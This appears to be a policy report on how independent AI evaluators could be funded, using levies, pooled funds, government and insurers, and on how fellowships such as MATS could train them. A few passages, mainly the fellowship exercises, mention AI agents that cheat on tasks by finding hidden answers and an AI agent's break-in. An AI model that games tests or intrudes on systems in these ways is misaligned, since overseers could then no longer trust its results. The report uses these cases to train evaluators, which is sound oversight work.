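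Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is the other's customer. In a letter on the day Anthropic announced the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that developers do no other significant business with their evaluators.

A limit on the share of income from one client should apply to the evaluation team as well as the whole firm. Accenture would easily pass a firm-wide limit. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole $200 million went to Accenture as fees, that would be only 0.3%. But the team doing the evaluations might get most of its income from Anthropic, and its managers would have to explain the loss of the account. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, and Andersen failed to expose Enron's fraud even though that was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue.

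### Five ways to pay an evaluator

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the work | How steady the income is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under evaluation | The developer | The developer | Steady while the developer is satisfied |
| Donors | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors or the developer | One to three years at a time; may fall with AI share prices |
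| A voluntary pooled fund | The fund | The fund, or developers that stop contributing or withdraw access | Depends on how far ahead contributors commit |
| Government, through taxes or a levy | A public body | The public body, or lawmakers who cut its budget | A levy can last for years; a yearly budget may change after an election |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, or a developer that changes insurer | Depends on how many developers buy cover |

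Even when someone else pays the evaluator, the developer can still control the information. Donors fund METR, but Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment. A developer can also turn away an evaluator that someone else has chosen and paid, unless a law guarantees access.

Who chooses the evaluator can matter as much as who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* uses this history to argue that developers should pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators.

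### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for separating payment from evaluation comes from industrial pollution audits in India. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that might pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the price.

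The system was failing. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* from J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on anti-poverty policies.

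The researchers took 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this might happen but not when.
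- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29% of reports. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from giving those plants better auditors.

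The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change relative to the normal variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues also tested whether more government inspections would help. Retired staff of the regulator doubled the number of visits from two to four a year, and the regulator cited more plants for violations. But in the preliminary results pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty. More evaluations of AI models may likewise do little if nobody has to act on the results.

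Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in 2015 and now requires random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Would the same system work for AI?

The experiment tested the changes together, so the effect of the central pool alone is unknown. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled, from less than the cost of an honest audit to slightly more. Some auditors may have become more accurate because they could afford to take the measurements. Comparing the same auditors under both systems doesn't rule this out, because they earned the higher fee only under the new one.

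The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would pay into one or what they would demand in return.

AI evaluations are harder to repeat than chimney measurements, which should come out similar when two engineers use the same equipment. Even good evaluators can disagree about whether a model could automate a developer's research. A second team could still rerun the tests and look for signs that the first team gave up too early. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having another auditor redo some audits with the same access. The developer would have to grant that access twice, and somebody would have to find a second team of experienced evaluators.

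Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only three teams are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two. An evaluator who expects to work at the same developer again in a few years may also hesitate to offend it.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat experiment and AI evaluation is enforcement. At some point in the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants. Most embedded evaluations of AI are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the evaluator can usually end the evaluation. A pooled fund for AI should therefore copy as much of the Gujarat package as it can, including the repeat checks, but it will still need some way to guarantee access.

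### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a funding pool that developers could start without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. That fund now appears to be winding down, so another organisation might have to take the lead.

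Each developer would pay a small fraction of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, into a fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society. Keeping the developers at a distance from the fund should also reduce the risk of breaking competition law, which can be a problem when rivals share resources.

The nonprofit would decide who qualifies as an assessor, based on criteria such as red-teaming experience and good internal security. It would also keep an up-to-date list of approved methods, and choose and pay an assessor for each developer. Assessors would have to step down after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain do. They could report interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

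When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the levy would have cost a leading company $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Capital spending has since grown a lot. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. If half of that were for general-purpose AI, Alphabet would owe about $51 million.

The table applies the levy to three imaginary developers. The first builds its own data centres, the second mostly does, and the third rents nearly all its computing.

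| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Levy at 0.05% | Rented computing | Levy if rent also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| B | $40 billion | $20 million | $10 billion | $25 million |
| C | $2 billion | $1 million | $30 billion | $16 million |
| **Total** | **$142 billion** | **$71 million** | **$40 billion** | **$91 million** |

Developer C could build models as capable as B's but would pay only a twentieth as much, because another company owns the data centres. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing. A fair levy should include rent, and should exempt the owner from paying again for the same chips.

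The largest contributor to a voluntary fund can also limit the fund's independence by threatening to stop contributing. Developer A, which supplies 70% of the $71 million, could do this after an unfavorable report.

### Making the fund compulsory

*Key Institutional Considerations*, published in November 2026, proposes that legislators require developers to pay in advance into a fund for evaluations. Two of its four authors work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and might benefit from the fund. But the proposal has good precedents. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials. American public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that oversees their auditors, and a government agency approves the board's budget.

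The fee would depend on how many model families a developer has, how much they change and how complex the assessment is, with a sliding scale to keep fees proportionate for smaller firms. This fee would track the cost of evaluation better than a levy on capital spending, but it would be harder to calculate and would give developers more to dispute.

The proposal divides control between two organisations. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified and check their work. A separately governed administrator, supervised by an allocation committee, would collect the money and hire evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. It would never see the findings, so it couldn't reward evaluators for favourable ones.

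To win an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan of what it would test and how. The administrator would first reject plans from evaluators that lacked the necessary expertise, staff or security, and compare prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, they would compete or take turns. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a missing skill, but could not choose the one it expected to be most lenient.

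The evaluator could claim part of its fee at each agreed stage, such as finishing data collection, handing over the evidence and submitting the final report. To be paid, it would have to show that certified staff did the work and followed the plan or justified any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes dividing the money among five accounts but doesn't specify how much should go in each. The assumed split below divides the $71 million from the first version of the levy and uses the earlier estimate of about $8.25 million a year for each developer covered.

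| Account | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | $25 million | One evaluation team for each of the three developers |
| Protected reserve | $30 million | $5 million to repeat a fifth of the work, and $25 million for incidents and bad years |
| Shared methods and new entrants | $10 million | New tests, training and grants to small evaluators |
| Public reporting | $2 million | Summaries of the findings |
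| Administration and oversight | $4 million | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits |
| **Total** | **$71 million** | |

The fund could pay for a second team for every developer with the $25 million it plans to save. But those teams would need about 35 more people, as many as METR employed in August. The levy could therefore start below 0.05% and rise as the field trains more evaluators.

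Existing laws only partly address this problem. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations qualify as official verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. If developers can choose and pay those auditors directly, Illinois will have a system much like the one that failed in Gujarat. Lawmakers have about a year to prevent this before the first audits.

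### Government money

A government evaluator doesn't need to please developers to get paid. The UK AI Security Institute can publish a report criticizing a developer without losing any of its budget, although it may lose access to that developer's next model.

A government that really wants evaluators can hire them, as the British institute did when it built a large technical team within three years. The usual objection is that governments hire slowly and pay badly. Most US civil servants on the standard pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000, well below the bottom of METR's salary range for technical staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, has far fewer resources.

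Governments can also pay outsiders to do the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists contracts and grants among the ways to get evaluations built. Contractors don't have to follow civil service pay limits, though a slow purchasing process could cancel out this advantage.

The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, can order a bank to undergo and pay for a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the bank appoints the expert. An AI regulator could use the same power but always appoint the expert itself. This arrangement would be quicker to set up than a pooled fund because it needs no money set aside in advance. It would work best after an incident or a suspicious report, since somebody first has to decide that a review is necessary.

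Political pressure is harder to avoid. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. A government hoping for a new data centre might dislike an unfavourable report on the company building it, and another government might want one on a company that had criticised its leaders.

A levy that goes straight to an independent body is safer than a budget that ministers renew every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests letting several governments appoint and remove the oversight body's board members, so that no single government controls it. That would protect the body from a hostile government, but the governments could take years to agree on the rules.

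### Payment by insurers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV testing organisations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because insurers lose money if tests are lax. But insurers learned which boilers were safe because boilers exploded often enough, and nobody has a record of claims for losing control of an AI system. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether.

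The developer also chooses the insurer. If one insurer demands six evaluators inside the company and another accepts a questionnaire, the developer may buy from the second or go uninsured. A law that required insurance and made developers clearly liable for harm would reduce this problem. Without such a law, few insurers could justify paying $8.25 million a year to evaluate a single customer. Insurers are more likely to pay for short tests of business software, so embedded evaluators will need other funding.

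### Safeguards while developers still pay

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of the year. It did not recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence about how well they work. With weeks left in the year, the most important new contract has Anthropic paying Accenture directly, so the paper's more modest safeguards are still useful.

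The first is disclosure. Evaluators would list their financial and advisory ties in a public register, and lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. This exception would keep more experts available, but it is risky in a team of six, where one shareholder may do much of the work. *Key Institutional Considerations* would exclude anyone who owns shares directly or whose close family does.

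Standard contract terms would stop a developer from shopping for the evaluator that asks for the least. For example, every contract could give evaluators the same minimum access and the same right to publish, and set the same limits on redactions. The arrangements of autumn 2026 differ on all three. Developers could agree on common terms now without spending money, and a public template would also save small evaluators some legal fees.

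Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving in either direction between a developer and its auditor. A one-year wait would give evaluators less reason to impress a developer that might hire them. It would also shut out some of the few people who know how developers work. When a long wait is impractical, *Frontier AI Auditing* would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead.

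*Key Institutional Considerations* also proposes strict limits on evaluators' other work for the same client. It would bar them from selling developers advice on fixing the problems they find, since that advice could become more lucrative than the evaluation. Because Accenture's business is so broad, Anthropic should publish everything it buys from or sells to Accenture.

Limits on income from one client are harder to apply. An evaluator with six equal clients gets about 17% of its income from each, which exceeds the accountants' 15% limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI may need a higher limit. A strict one could exclude specialist evaluators and leave the work to firms like Accenture, which have thousands of other customers and would meet any limit.

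### Who would control the pool?

Developers could still influence a compulsory fund by lobbying over its fees or asking for seats on its committees. Evaluators could capture it too, because the people best able to judge a plan for testing AI agents have often worked with the people who wrote it. Bak-Coleman's complaint about overlapping careers would apply to the committee as much as to the evaluators.

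*Frontier AI Auditing* would give people from outside both industries a significant share of the oversight board's seats. Former bank supervisors or aircraft safety investigators would be good candidates, because they know how companies put pressure on inspectors. They would need technical advisers, who shouldn't vote on contracts for their friends.

A voluntary fund can partly protect evaluators from the company that pays them. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, is funded this way. Meta put $130 million to cover six years into a trust that it can't take back. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end one unless a separate group of trustees agrees. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. Developers setting up a similar five-year fund for evaluators should commit the next five years' money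 well before the first five run out, so that no evaluator is writing a critical report while the developer decides whether to renew the funding.

The rules that protect a fund could also favour large consultancies, because certificates, security reviews and detailed bids cost a team of six almost as much as a team of 60. Developers might sue over a report that hurts their share price, and the damages could be far larger than a small evaluator's fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.

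Payment by stages is another barrier for small evaluators, though it would hardly affect a firm as large as Accenture. The six-person team budgeted earlier spends about $440,000 a month before adding to its reserve. If its first payment arrived after three months, it would need $1.3 million in the bank to start.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes reducing the paperwork for small evaluators and letting several organisations bid together under one lead. Consultancies have the staff to lead such a group, but they would then control the specialists' pay. The fund could avoid this by paying each member of the group directly. It should also pay a third of every fee when the contract is signed, which would cost it little and let a small team bid without first finding a donor.

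## How to run a fellowship that trains evaluators

A pooled fund that could afford a second evaluation team at every developer would still have to find people to staff those teams. Fellowships supply some of them. The largest is MATS, an American nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor, and most then continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS trains safety researchers of all kinds, so a programme for evaluators can copy much of its structure but needs different content.

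The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Anthropic's fellowship is full-time and lasts four months. Its stipend totals a little over $65,000, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | SPAR, spring 2026 | Anthropic Fellows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 weeks, full-time | Three months, part-time | Four months, full-time |
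| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | None | About $16,700 a month |
| Mentors | Researchers at developers, nonprofits and elsewhere | Volunteers giving 2 to 10 hours a week | Anthropic's researchers |
| Afterwards | 6 to 12 more months for most fellows | Optional extension | A job at Anthropic for over 35% of past fellows |

Policy programmes place people closer to government. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, hosts visitors for up to a year. In 2025, its alumni went to places including the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows whose projects include improving how the government evaluates AI models before using them.

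### Whom to admit and how to test them

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that an AI model screened out about 10% of them. The model then scored the rest. In the main research track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Mentors reviewed the 804 applicants who got through and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, or one for every 17 applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

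MATS (2026) tested these methods and found that their scores were good at identifying people whom no mentor would want, but that ranking the best applicants against each other was mostly guesswork. Programmes should therefore be modest about their choices. Among applicants who reached the last stage, someone whom a mentor ranked had a 68% chance of having a higher score than someone whom no mentor ranked, compared with 50% by chance. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything measured at application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with usable data.

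The standard coding test did worst. In three cohorts, scores helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of fellows, so the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. This recommendation goes slightly beyond the evidence, because mentors rated only admitted fellows, most of whom had done well on the test, and a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship with later performance. A better reason to give the test less weight is that AI agents can now do much of the coding that such tests measure.

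A test of research judgement, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research plan, did somewhat better. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the best grade and 12% of those with the worst. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* also reports that MATS caught 24 of the 393 test-takers misusing AI tools, and that these 24 scored almost the same on average as the top group. An unsupervised written test may therefore measure how well an applicant uses a chatbot.

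A programme for evaluators should test applicants live for about two hours. Applicants could read the record of an AI agent that passed a task by finding the hidden answer, then explain whether the pass should count and what they would check next. Evaluators do this work every week, and an experienced one can judge an applicant's answer in a few minutes.

Mentors also need guidance on what to look for in applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors who study models' capabilities tended to give lower rankings to applicants with higher soft-skills scores, other things being equal. This result comes from one cohort and may be due to chance. But an embedded evaluator has to question a developer's staff and argue over redactions, so a programme that selected against those skills would train people poorly suited to the job.

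References from people at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to selection. They are useful, but relying on them favours applicants who already know the field, who are the easiest to check but add the least to the field's independence. The programme could reserve a third of its places for accountants, security investigators and others without such contacts, and rely more on the live test when selecting them.

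### Mentors and length

MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Applicants choose whom they want to work with, and mentors rank the applicants. Asking for this choice late is better, because many applicants end up with mentors they hadn't originally picked. Each fellow has a research manager, who checks progress, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice.

Research managers matter more in a programme for evaluators because experienced evaluators are so scarce. A mentor who gives ten hours a week for three months loses more than three weeks of working time. If a research manager handles the routine problems and the mentor spends two hours a week on the difficult ones, the mentor loses only about three and a half days.

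A twelve-week fellowship is long enough to complete a small project but often too short to judge the fellow. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some said three months often didn't show whether a fellow could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. An evaluator that needs staff soon may prefer the short trial, though a candidate with a good job is unlikely to leave it for four weeks.

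MATS has started a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced people, and better evaluations are among the problems it wants residents to work on. *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* gives a limit of 30 residents a year. The residency may do more for evaluation than another 30 junior fellows would, because some residents could soon supervise others.

### Stipend and computing

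MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and found that 30% would have come without any stipend. This is a poor argument for paying less, because the survey covered only people who had accepted a place and so missed anyone who couldn't afford to come. A recent graduate can live on $6,400 a month when housing is free, but a security engineer with a mortgage probably can't. Anthropic pays about 2.6 times as much in cash, although its fellows have to find their own housing.

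MATS has rapidly increased its computing budgets, from $12,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 to $8,000 a month in the autumn and up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows in winter 2027. Even the winter maximum, about $44,000 over 12 weeks, is less than half the $95,000 estimated earlier for one round of tests on 38 long tasks. Fellows learning to evaluate agents should therefore share a budget and run a few long tests together.

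AI developers donate some of MATS's computing. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values OpenAI's 2026 gift of software access at $120,000 and a Google award from November 2025 at $100,000. Both are small compared with MATS's cash income, so a fellowship for independent evaluators could decline such gifts and buy its own tokens.

### Extensions and jobs

About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay for the extension, which pays $7,680 a month under the latest terms. MATS decides who can stay by asking mentors and having reviewers assess fellows' work without knowing whose it is. Fellows in an earlier cohort said they often had no work to show an employer until the extension, so a programme that can't fund an extension should probably admit fewer people and keep them longer.

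For evaluators, the extension should be a placement with an evaluation team. Teichman's interviewees valued experience of working with someone more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. They also wanted mentors to assess every fellow on the same qualities, such as judgement, speed, communication and independence, because academic references praise everyone. A standard form would take a mentor perhaps an hour and could save several employers from having to run a work trial.

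Aspiring policy staff need a different kind of placement, in a congressional office or government agency. The interviewees thought working there was far more useful than writing a policy paper alone. A fellow who spent 2027 helping Illinois prepare for its compulsory audits, for example, would learn things that a course couldn't teach.

### What MATS costs per fellow

MATS lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. About 96% came from Coefficient Giving and from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, so MATS depends on one source of money as heavily as Epoch AI does. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that it was supporting 100 fellows twice a year. Dividing the donations by 200 fellows gives about $104,000 each.

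That is only a rough upper estimate, mainly because donations and spending happen at different times. Almost three-quarters of the 2025 money arrived in two payments, one about halfway through the year's second cohort and the other after it ended, so much of it was presumably for 2026, when MATS was planning larger cohorts and a third one each year. It listed only $6.2 million in donations for 2024. If it trained 200 people in each of the two years, donations averaged about $68,000 per fellow across both years.

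If three-quarters of fellows stay for six months after a three-month programme, the average fellow is there for seven and a half months, and the extension makes up 60% of the time a donor funds. The $104,000 then works out at about $14,000 a month.

The list leaves out mentors' salaries, which their employers pay, and the computing that developers provide for free. A forum post cited earlier put MATS's 2025 funding at nearly $40 million, almost twice the listed total, possibly because the post counted money promised for later years. A donor should ask MATS for its actual spending by cohort, with the extension shown separately.

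### Where alumni go

| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, latest figures | Alumni who finished before 2026; no response rate given | 75% work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, latest figures | Alumni; no response rate given | 10% co-founded an active AI safety start-up |
| MATS survey, autumn 2025 | 123 volunteers; no response rate given | At least half in most cohorts work for AI safety organisations |
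| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 replies, a 46% response rate | 49% employed or interning in AI alignment or control; 29% researching it independently |
| Anthropic | Past fellows; number not given | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time; over 80% produced papers |

The 75% includes people who do safety work at developers, and the autumn 2025 survey provides no reliable way to separate them out. MATS's results by cohort put 94% of the latest group at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading developers, so either the categories overlap or the figures contain a mistake. Anthropic gives a clear share for its own fellowship, but that programme exists partly to recruit for Anthropic.

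MATS doesn't give the share of its alumni who work at independent evaluators, which is the figure this kind of donor needs most. It names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute among their employers. One former fellow, Joseph Bloom, leads the institute's work on model transparency. Another, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, tested GPT-4 for METR before the model's release and then co-founded a company that built an automatic red-teaming tool.

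Founders may matter more than the average graduate. MATS counts more than 30 organisations started by alumni, including Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He met people there he trusted enough to start an organisation with. If he is right, that one cohort produced an evaluator that now has six people inside OpenAI, a result that is hard to see in the percentage of alumni employed.

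### Would they have done it anyway?

Alumni with good news tend to answer surveys more often, which could skew the results. MATS sent its 2024 survey to about 157 people, of whom 72 (46%) replied, and about 56 of those were working on AI safety. The true share was between 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on AI safety, and 90%, if all of them were.

Selection is a bigger problem than missing responses. MATS picks people who are already able and keen to work on AI safety, and many would have found a job in it without the programme. Research on elite colleges faces the same difficulty. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compares students who applied to similar colleges but attended different ones. For men, the apparent benefit of a more selective college disappeared once the comparison allowed for who got in.

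MATS could run a similar test with its waiting list. It would compare what the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on the list were doing two years later. It should keep everyone in their original group, even those who turned down an offer or later got in from the list, because otherwise the keenest people would be overrepresented among the fellows.

Suppose 75% of applicants offered a place worked in AI safety after two years, compared with 50% of those on the waiting list. The programme's effect would be 25 percentage points. At $104,000 per fellow, each additional person in the field would have cost about $418,000. Dividing by the full 75% would give $139,000, making the programme look three times as cost-effective as it is.

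One cohort is too small to give a precise answer, since comparing groups of 126 and 63 would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Pooling six similar cohorts would lower that threshold to about eight points. The waiting list is also an imperfect comparison group, because mentors liked those applicants a little less.

MATS could measure its effect on fellows by awarding some places by lottery. It already knows that it can't rank strong applicants accurately, so it could accept the 90 it rates highest and draw the last 36 at random from the next 99. The quality of the cohort would barely change, and comparing the 36 who got places with the 63 who didn't would be fair. Some mentors would dislike losing their favourite applicant, so it might be easier to begin with mentors who have no strong preference.

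Even this test could overstate the benefit to the field, because a fellowship that strengthens someone's CV without improving their skills may only help them take a job from another good applicant. In the autumn 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs and 21 said a mentor's reference had helped them.

### How many places are for evaluation?

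For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2 December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and labelled each with its research themes. Pivotal is a research fellowship in London, and AI Safety Camp runs part-time projects for teams online. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn.

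Training places are harder to count than project themes because a project may have one fellow or five, and a part-time place at SPAR provides much less practice than a full-time one at MATS. Many evaluation projects involve writing a new benchmark and publishing a paper, which teaches fellows to build a test but not to investigate a developer that controls the evidence.

None of MATS's seven tracks is specifically for evaluation. Its main research track includes evaluations and red-teaming, alongside interpretability and several other subjects. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people with offers had chosen that track, though some had chosen others too. If a quarter of the 107 worked on evaluation, that would be about 27 people. The quarter is a guess, and anyone with Garg's list could improve on it by asking each mentor how many fellows will test a model and report on the results.

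### A programme for evaluators

A fellowship can base its teaching on the work evaluators do. The exercises below use public models and published documents, so a programme can run them without any developer's permission.

| Skill | Exercise | How to tell if the fellow has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Write a long computer task that a current model fails | A colleague can't find a shortcut or an unfair instruction |
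| Reading transcripts | Look for cheating in 50 records of an agent's work | The fellow finds most of the planted cases without many false alarms |
| Drawing out abilities | Improve a model's poor score on a known test | The new score is close to an experienced team's |
| Judging evidence | Review a developer's published risk report | The fellow spots the main gaps that METR found in the same report |
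| Questioning staff | Interview former developer employees who play a company's managers | The fellow learns a fact that the managers reveal only if asked |
| Investigating incidents | Reconstruct a break-in by an AI agent from computer logs | The account matches what happened |
| Reporting honestly | Rewrite a report after a colleague removes a third of the evidence | Readers can tell which conclusions depend on the missing part |

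An ordinary research fellowship is most likely to leave out training in interviewing and reporting. A fellow who has only written papers may never have worked with evidence chosen by the organization being evaluated.

A sensible first version would take 24 fellows a year. They would spend six weeks on the exercises and another six in groups of three, with each group testing a public model from start to finish and publishing the result. The 16 strongest fellows would then work at an evaluation organization for six months. They should start on new tasks and transcripts, because a developer may not want trainees inside the company or working with an unreleased model.

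| Yearly cost | $ million | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends for three months | 0.72 | $10,000 a month each |
| Housing, meals and travel | 0.29 | $4,000 a month each |
| Computing | 0.58 | $8,000 a month each |
| Programme staff | 0.60 | Three people at $200,000 |
| Mentors' time | 0.56 | 1.2 years of an evaluator's time at $470,000 a year |
| Six-month placements | 1.73 | 16 people, each with $10,000 a month in stipend and $8,000 in computing |
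| **Total** | **4.48** | |

This comes to about $187,000 per fellow, well above the figure for MATS. The higher stipend should attract mid-career people, and the budget pays evaluation organizations for their mentors' time, a cost that MATS's donation list doesn't show. If ten of the 24 fellows became evaluators and wouldn't have otherwise, the program would have spent about $450,000 per additional evaluator, slightly less than the cost of employing one for a year.

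Computer security is the best place to look for experienced applicants. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals. An evaluation organisation could ask to host some M3 fellows before setting up its own programme. The map also lists a new residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, which will compete for some of the same people.

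### Training staff for the developers

A donor may reasonably object to paying for training that ends with a job at Anthropic. Developers can afford to train their own staff, and they pay far more than evaluators do. Many fellowship mentors work at developers, so fellows naturally hope to join the teams they already know.

Supporters of fellowships reply that safety staff inside developers do useful work too. When METR finds a weakness in a company's monitoring, somebody at the company has to fix it. Independent evaluators also employ so few people that a small number of recruits makes a large difference. Suppose developers employ 5,000 technical staff and independent evaluators employ 250. If 35 of 100 graduates join developers and 15 join evaluators, the developers' technical staff grows by 0.7% and the evaluators' staff by 6%.

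This is a good defence of a general safety fellowship, but a weak one for a programme whose donors want independent evaluators. Such a programme should choose most of its mentors from evaluation organisations and measure its success by how many graduates work at one two years later. It could also pay those graduates a bonus of, say, $20,000. Requiring graduates to repay their stipend if they joined a developer would probably put off the best applicants, who have other offers.

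Any fellow who applies for a job at a developer should tell the programme and stop work on that developer's models. METR's experience in November showed how bad it looks when an evaluator is discussing a job with the company they are assessing.

### More juniors than jobs

The other common objection is that the field can't employ all the people it trains. Teichman's interviewees said that even organisations with money lacked senior staff to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little help. Garg writes that most of his applications for short-term AI safety research jobs have failed so far. MATS planned at least 240 places for 2026 in its summer and winter cohorts alone, while METR had 35 staff in August.

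*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though most people in the field agree that research isn't its most neglected career. Evaluators also need operations staff and research managers, and few fellowships train either. MATS's new track for founders and organisers partly addresses this gap.

MATS's 75% figure suggests that most graduates find work. But in the 2024 survey, 29% were researching independently, which may mean living on a short grant because no organisation had a job for them. Founders create some jobs, but a new evaluation organisation run by three recent fellows will also need experienced staff.

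AI may make the surplus worse. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents at AI companies could already complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if the results were easy to check. The agents were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to run tests therefore prepares them for work that agents will soon do.

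The size of a cohort should depend on the jobs available. Before opening applications, the programme could ask each evaluator to state in writing how many juniors it will supervise next year. If the evaluators can take only eight, the programme should admit about 12 fellows and spend the money it saves on training research managers, so that the evaluators can take more juniors the following year.

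## How to check whether funding has expanded evaluation

Grants and fellowships can double an evaluator's staff while people outside the developers learn little more about the developers' models. To check whether its money worked, a funder should record a few measures before the first payment and again after one and two years. Six practical measures are the number of developers covered, the number of assessments published, the share of evaluations in system cards that outsiders did, the depth of access evaluators had, the time from test to publication, and the decisions that changed as a result.

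### What the six measures miss

Publications are the easiest to count. METR's updates page lists eight assessments of a named developer's models or systems from March to early November 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. But six of the eight concern Anthropic and the other two OpenAI, so coverage did not rise fourfold along with the number of assessments. The page also leaves out some of METR's biggest projects, such as its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR features on its home page. A funder should decide what counts as an assessment before the grant starts and use the same definition each time.

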